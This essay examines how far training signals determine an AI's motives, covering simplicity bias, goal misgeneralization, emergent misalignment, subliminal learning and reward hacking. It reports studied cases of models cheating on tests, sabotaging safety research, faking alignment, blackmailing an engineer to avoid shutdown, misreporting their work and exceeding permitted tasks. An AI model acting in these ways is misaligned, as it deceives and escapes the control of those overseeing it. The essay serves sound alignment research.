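There is reason to think that large networks also favour simple circuits, so a small genome is not necessary for that preference. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist explains that more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones. To a first approximation, training then works like drawing random networks until one fits the data.

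A single artificial neuron is enough to show the effect. Give it two inputs, each +1 or −1, and let it answer yes when

w1x1 + w2x2 + b > 0

There are 16 possible rules for two inputs. If we draw w1, w2 and b at random from the same bell curve, centred on zero, each of the six rules that depend on at most one input comes up 10.8% of the time. Each of the eight "and" and "or" rules comes up 4.4% of the time. The remaining two never come up, because a single neuron can't express them.

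Let x1 record whether an object belongs to someone else, x2 whether anyone is watching, and "yes" mean leaving the object alone. Suppose the training examples show the neuron leaving other people's things alone when watched, and taking its own things whether watched or not. Two rules fit:

- leave other people's things alone (10.8%);
- leave them alone only when someone is watching (4.4%).

Of the random neurons that fit, 71% follow the honest rule. This supports Alexander's suggestion that "never steal" might win without a special instinct. But if the examples never show the neuron taking its own things while watched, "leave everything alone when watched" also fits and is exactly as simple as the honest rule, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favor either one.

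The dialogue also mentions researchers who examined a network trained on modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times, and confirmed that it had learned an algorithm for addition. But networks memorise random facts if the training data contain nothing else. Data that require a complicated solution therefore override the preference for simplicity, whereas a genome's size is a hard limit.

Simplicity also depends on what a system already contains. Sharing another person's pain takes little extra wiring in a brain that already uses its own feelings to simulate other people and predict what they will do. A network that has learned to predict people from text may have no such feelings to reuse. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here, because a general preference for simplicity wouldn't supply feelings that the network lacks.

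The optimist in the dialogue attributes human drives to evolution's sparse feedback. The only feedback from selection is which genes became more common, so the simplest solution depends on many accidents of the ancestral environment. With billions of training examples, the solution depends much less on accidents. The pessimist answers that developers then apply reinforcement learning, which provides far less information per token, so the optimist's reassurance applies mainly to pre-training.

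### Circuits that selection couldn't reach

Backpropagation can also build circuits out of changes that help very little on their own. If adjusting each of a billion weights would lower the loss by a billionth of a unit, one step can adjust them all and lower the loss by about one unit. Natural selection has almost no effect on changes that small. In a population of 10,000 breeding animals, whether a mutation with a fitness advantage much below 1 in 20,000 spreads depends mainly on chance.

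Language models are the clearest evidence of what finer credit assignment can do. They start from random weights and learn fluent English, and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* can't imagine breeding an animal to do that. Breeders mostly work with variation a species already has, because waiting for new mutations takes too long.

The same ability could produce mechanisms that nobody wants. A network could build a specialised circuit for fooling one particular examiner, which an animal could hardly inherit, through millions of small changes, provided each made a favourable verdict slightly more likely. Marks fears that an AI could similarly learn to put subtle errors in its work that its overseers miss. A trick that earns nothing until it is complete would also be hard to learn through gradient descent, because there would be no slope to follow.

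### Breeders choose the target

Selective breeding combines a chosen target with coarse credit assignment, since a breeder decides what to reward but can only select whole animals. If a breeder keeps one puppy from each litter of eight, each choice conveys at most three bits. Fifty litters per generation for a hundred generations provide at most 15,000 bits, or about 1.9 kilobytes, less than a sixth of what 100,000 preference choices could provide. Yet dogs respond to human faces with oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, and have smaller adrenal glands than wolves. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted. So selection for a well-chosen target can achieve a lot with coarse credit and few bits, at least when mammalian brains already supply most of what the target requires.

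The pessimist in the dialogue gives two examples of selection going wrong. When experimenters selected for small insect populations, the insects evolved to cannibalise larvae rather than breed less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got more aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

Finer credit assignment wouldn't have stopped the hens from becoming bullies. Suppose a bully lays 10 more eggs than an ordinary hen but causes its neighbours to lay 15 fewer in total. Its own score goes up by 10, while the coop produces 5 fewer eggs. A method that could adjust every synapse to raise each hen's own score would produce more effective bullies sooner. The breeder could prevent this by scoring whole coops, without changing how credit reaches the genes.

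Even with dogs, good behaviour under familiar conditions doesn't show how they would act with much greater abilities. The optimist expects dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty to remain roughly loyal as they became smarter than us. One advocate of the breeding comparison is less sure, and imagines superintelligent dogs replacing us with more devoted owners.

### What each side has to assume

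The optimists need to show that a better score leads to a better motive. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* points out that specifying a safe target is only part of the problem, because the AI also has to pursue that target rather than something that merely coincided with it during training. Each position also depends on a narrower assumption that researchers could test.

| Position | Assumption | Observation that would bear on it |
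|---|---|---|
| Pope's two levels | Developers supervise most of an AI's learning | Whether systems that keep learning after release retain the motives they had in tests |
| Belrose and Pope on secret plans | Unwanted motives are active in training and hurt performance | Whether a deliberately planted motive fades during further training, both when training examples activate it and when they never do |
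| Byrnes on secret desires | Powerful AI will acquire desires through a cruder rule than gradient descent | Whether systems trained that way keep costly motives longer than networks trained by backpropagation |
| Yudkowsky on empathy | Concern for others depends on inherited parts and a particular evolutionary history | Whether networks without either show such concern in situations unlike their training, when helping earns no reward |

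## What the training signal leaves undetermined

To train a model with gradient descent, developers first have to turn their intention into something a computer can score, and backpropagation works only from those scores. Whether a better score also means a better motive depends on how much of the intention the scores capture.

### From intention to behaviour

Suppose developers want an assistant that gives sound health advice. The path from that wish to a user's screen has six steps:

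1. The developers decide that the assistant should be accurate and should admit when it is unsure.
2. They write guidelines, and raters follow these to choose the better of two answers.
3. A reward model learns to predict the choices, and its scores go into a loss.
4. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss for every weight.
5. Each weight moves a small step.
6. People ask the finished model questions, many of them unlike any in training.

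A lot can get lost at step 2. Suppose that in every pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. The raters choose it for its accuracy, but the record contains only the choice. Raters who simply liked long answers would have produced the same record, and so the same loss, gradients and weights. If V is what the developers value, R the ratings, G the gradients and W the final weights, the data processing inequality gives

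I(V; W) ≤ I(V; G) ≤ I(V; R)

for given starting weights and questions. The network may already have learned from human text that people want health advice to be accurate, and this could tip the balance towards accuracy. More precise gradients could not.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes how both ratings and rules lose information about desired behaviour. A preference rating combines several considerations into one judgment, so it doesn't show which of them earned the reward. Written principles state broad values without fully settling how to apply them. The paper's method splits a general document of principles into separate rubric items, each with its own weight in the reward. Developers can then reduce the influence of a bias in the ratings, such as a bias toward flattery. The method helps because it adds information before any gradient is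 calculated.

Step 6 raises a different problem. The weights determine an answer to every possible question, but the ratings cover only some of them.

### Two motives with the same loss

Imagine a robot that has to go left or right to reach a coin. One input to its network is +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. Another input does the same for a door, but the door is bigger, so this input is +3 or −3. The output is

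w1 × coin + w2 × door

and the robot goes right if the output is positive. In training, the coin always lies beside the door, and the target is +1 when both are on the right and −1 when both are on the left.

A robot with weights of 1 and 0 follows only the coin, and one with weights of 0 and ⅓ follows only the door. Both have zero loss on every training case, so even a million such cases provide no information about which motive the developers wanted.

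If both weights start at zero, each correction to the door's weight is three times the correction to the coin's, because the door's input is three times as large. Training ends with weights of 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the door, where the loss and all its derivatives are zero. If the coin is then on the left and the door on the right, the output is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and the robot goes to the door. Every derivative was exact, but the size of an input, which the developers may never have thought about, determined what the robot pursues.

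Training cases with the coin and the door on opposite sides would determine the weights. If the target follows the coin, only a weight of 1 on the coin and 0 on the door fits all the cases.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is an early demonstration of this problem in trained agents. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which they had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The great variety among the randomly generated levels didn't help, because the coin's position never changed. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

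Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on them. A mixture of motives, like the robot's weights of 0.1 and 0.3, would explain this.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues compare the pursuit of such proxies to people's pursuit of food and love instead of descendants.

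*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins placed anywhere else in it. The developers' signal in these games was correct but contained too little information, and a small amount more of the right kind was enough to fix it.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour outside that task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

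Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models didn't become broadly misaligned on the standard test questions. Writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user is consistent with both a bad programming habit and a generally malicious character. When the user asks for insecure code to teach a course, the request explains the code without any malice.

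A model's earlier training seems to influence which explanation of new training data it adopts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict its alignment scores afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to see whether training could reach a better-aligned solution. They found no strong example of a run that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned, though such a solution may still exist.

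Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether harmless data dilutes the effect. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The model had learned a condition present in the data, the presence of fish, but applied it far beyond recipes.

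Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure training examples, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned.

Emergent misalignment is mainly a case of unexpected generalisation. The training examples were harmful, so the signal also contained some wrong information, but none of it concerned Nazis or medicine. The size of the effect is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the correction depended largely on differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026)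 adds that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly. It also cites evidence that the usual score changes substantially with the judge and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A training signal can also contain information that nobody meant to include. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their design:

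1. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to cats.
3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. The student answers 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often picks the teacher's animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it may even answer with cat puns.

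A short calculation shows how unrelated data can do this. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small list of changes, δ, which includes the love of cats. For some sequence of numbers, let g be the gradient of the student's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·δ. Training the student to match the teacher with a squared-error loss moves its weights by

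η(g·δ)g

where η is the learning rate. The extent to which this step points along δ is η(g·δ)², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights, including those that have nothing to do with the subject.

The argument depends on teacher and student having started from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some in small open models from the Pythia family. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any student in a control group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pre-training data in a different order, 19% of students did,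 typically by 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the frequencies of the numbers carried the preference. They replaced every number in the sequences with a random one, drawn at the frequencies found in the first positions of the teacher's answers. The scrambled sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in another family of models. A reader would not notice slight biases of this kind in a single sequence. But if a teacher started 12% of its numbers with a 7 instead of 10%, there would be 12,000 such numbers among 100,000 instead of 10,000, while chance alone would move the count by only about 100.

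Subliminal learning is a case of wrong information, because the numbers contain information about the teacher that the developers did not want to pass on. Fine credit assignment doesn't prevent this, and in the calculation above the gradient itself transfers the trait to the student. But a fondness for cats is a modest example of a value. Most experiments also used teachers that love the animal, so they don't show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept of a cat, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out.

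### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose tests had such flaws. The models learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that passing required wrong answers. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected results into its code, and the instructions hinted at these tricks. Training lasted only 24 steps of four problems each. Even if the model had written a hundred answers to every problem, the pass-or-fail results would have carried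 at most 1.2 kilobytes of information.

The experimenters then gave the models chances to misbehave in other ways, such as blackmailing someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved much more often than models trained on problems without the flaws.

In another version, researchers used one sentence of the training instructions to tell the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable. This is called inoculation prompting. The model again learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as a model that had never cheated. The reward rule was the same in both versions, so it can't explain why the training generalised differently; that depended on how the instructions framed the cheating.

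Jose and Stastny also tried to change the framing before the reinforcement learning began, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. When documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions, as intended. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association more reliably than they can override an old one. This explanation is plausible but not established, since they tested a single model with four or five training runs per condition.

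The training signal in these experiments carried wrong information, because the tests rewarded the opposite of what a developer would want. The cheating then generalised unexpectedly to blackmail and false accusations. Inoculation prompting prevents much of this spread, but Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour can remain and reappear in response to a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculating instruction, to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the same instruction appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

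### Training on reasons and principles

Developers have also shaped models' behaviour successfully, and some of the best results came from small amounts of well-chosen text. In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dealt with this.

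They think the main cause was a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the scenario the model acted on its own with software tools. It apparently relied instead on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which supports this explanation. On this account, the original failure occurred because the safety training carried too little information about how to behave in that situation.

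The obvious remedy was to train the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
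| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row's examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they are much less like the tests. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

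These results fit the distinction between throughput and relevance. All the sets showed good behaviour, but an unexplained refusal to blackmail someone is compatible with many motives, including a habit of ignoring such opportunities. Adding an explanation rules out more of these motives. The explanation doesn't prove that the model acts for the reasons stated, but it shows which reasons the developers want.

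Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents didn't target the blackmail scenario. In smaller models, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Other researchers, cited by Jose and Stastny, found that the effects of similar training often did not survive later stages. The results may differ because the later training differed. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

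Written principles can also help outside Anthropic's training process. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small adapters on text generated from a constitution. The adapters made models better at resisting attempts to talk them into harmful behaviour, although the training text contained no such attempts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and power seeking, in models of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. Three to five tests measured each failure, and a method scored zero unless it improved the results on every test. This made it hard to succeed by learning the quirks of one test.

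For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. In a separate trial, an agent prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. At 500 tokens per example and one bit per token, the examples come to about 150 kilobytes.

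So a small, relevant signal can change how a pretrained model behaves across many situations, which supports the optimists. The evidence comes from measuring behaviour on failures that researchers could already describe. Anthropic employees took part in both studies, which relied heavily on the companies' own tests and models. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

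### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to perform. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name in the reports.

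Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", meaning it gave up less often when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

We would expect that trade-off if the training signal rewarded finished tasks without clearly separating persistence within the user's instructions from persistence beyond them, since both help a model finish more tasks. But OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training to confirm this. The cause could equally be wrong information in the signal, such as rewards for reports that sounded successful, or unexpected generalisation from another part of the training. The case does show that a leading developer with full access to a model's weights and gradients can still produce a new version that is less honest than the old one.

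### Can developers find and correct the failures?

Optimists reply that developers can test a model, find what went wrong and train it again. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra partly supports this, since tests revealed the problem before release. The work on blackmail supports it more fully, because developers found a failure, identified a likely cause and nearly eliminated the failure in their tests.

Further training works less well when it covers only the situations that developers thought to test. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had become misaligned by learning insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Adding the Python-string instruction raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41%, whereas the original model's rate was zero. This is a large improvement, but a rate that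 low is easy to miss. A tester who included the instruction and collected 100 answers would have a 66% chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

Correcting a failure can also make the remaining misbehaviour harder to measure. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can stop a model from failing it without removing much of the problem, so they now check their remedies on tests that differ from the training data.

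Fixing one failure does not mean that the next model will have none. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in leading models acting as agents. A model that is aware of its training may also behave in ways that limit what the training changes.

Automated research may speed up the corrections, but it too depends on a good test. Monitoring by Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of their agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a larger concern about research whose results are difficult to check. Even honest agents could make systematic errors in such research that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, leaving everyone confident in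 a model that isn't aligned.

The evidence therefore supports the optimists' reply well for failures that researchers can describe and test in several independent ways. Success on the ethical-advice data suggests that corrections can sometimes also work in untested situations. But a correction, like any training example, distinguishes two motives only if they would lead to different actions in that case, or if the example conveys which reason should count. The evidence so far doesn't show that developers can reliably find such examples for motives they haven't yet suspected.
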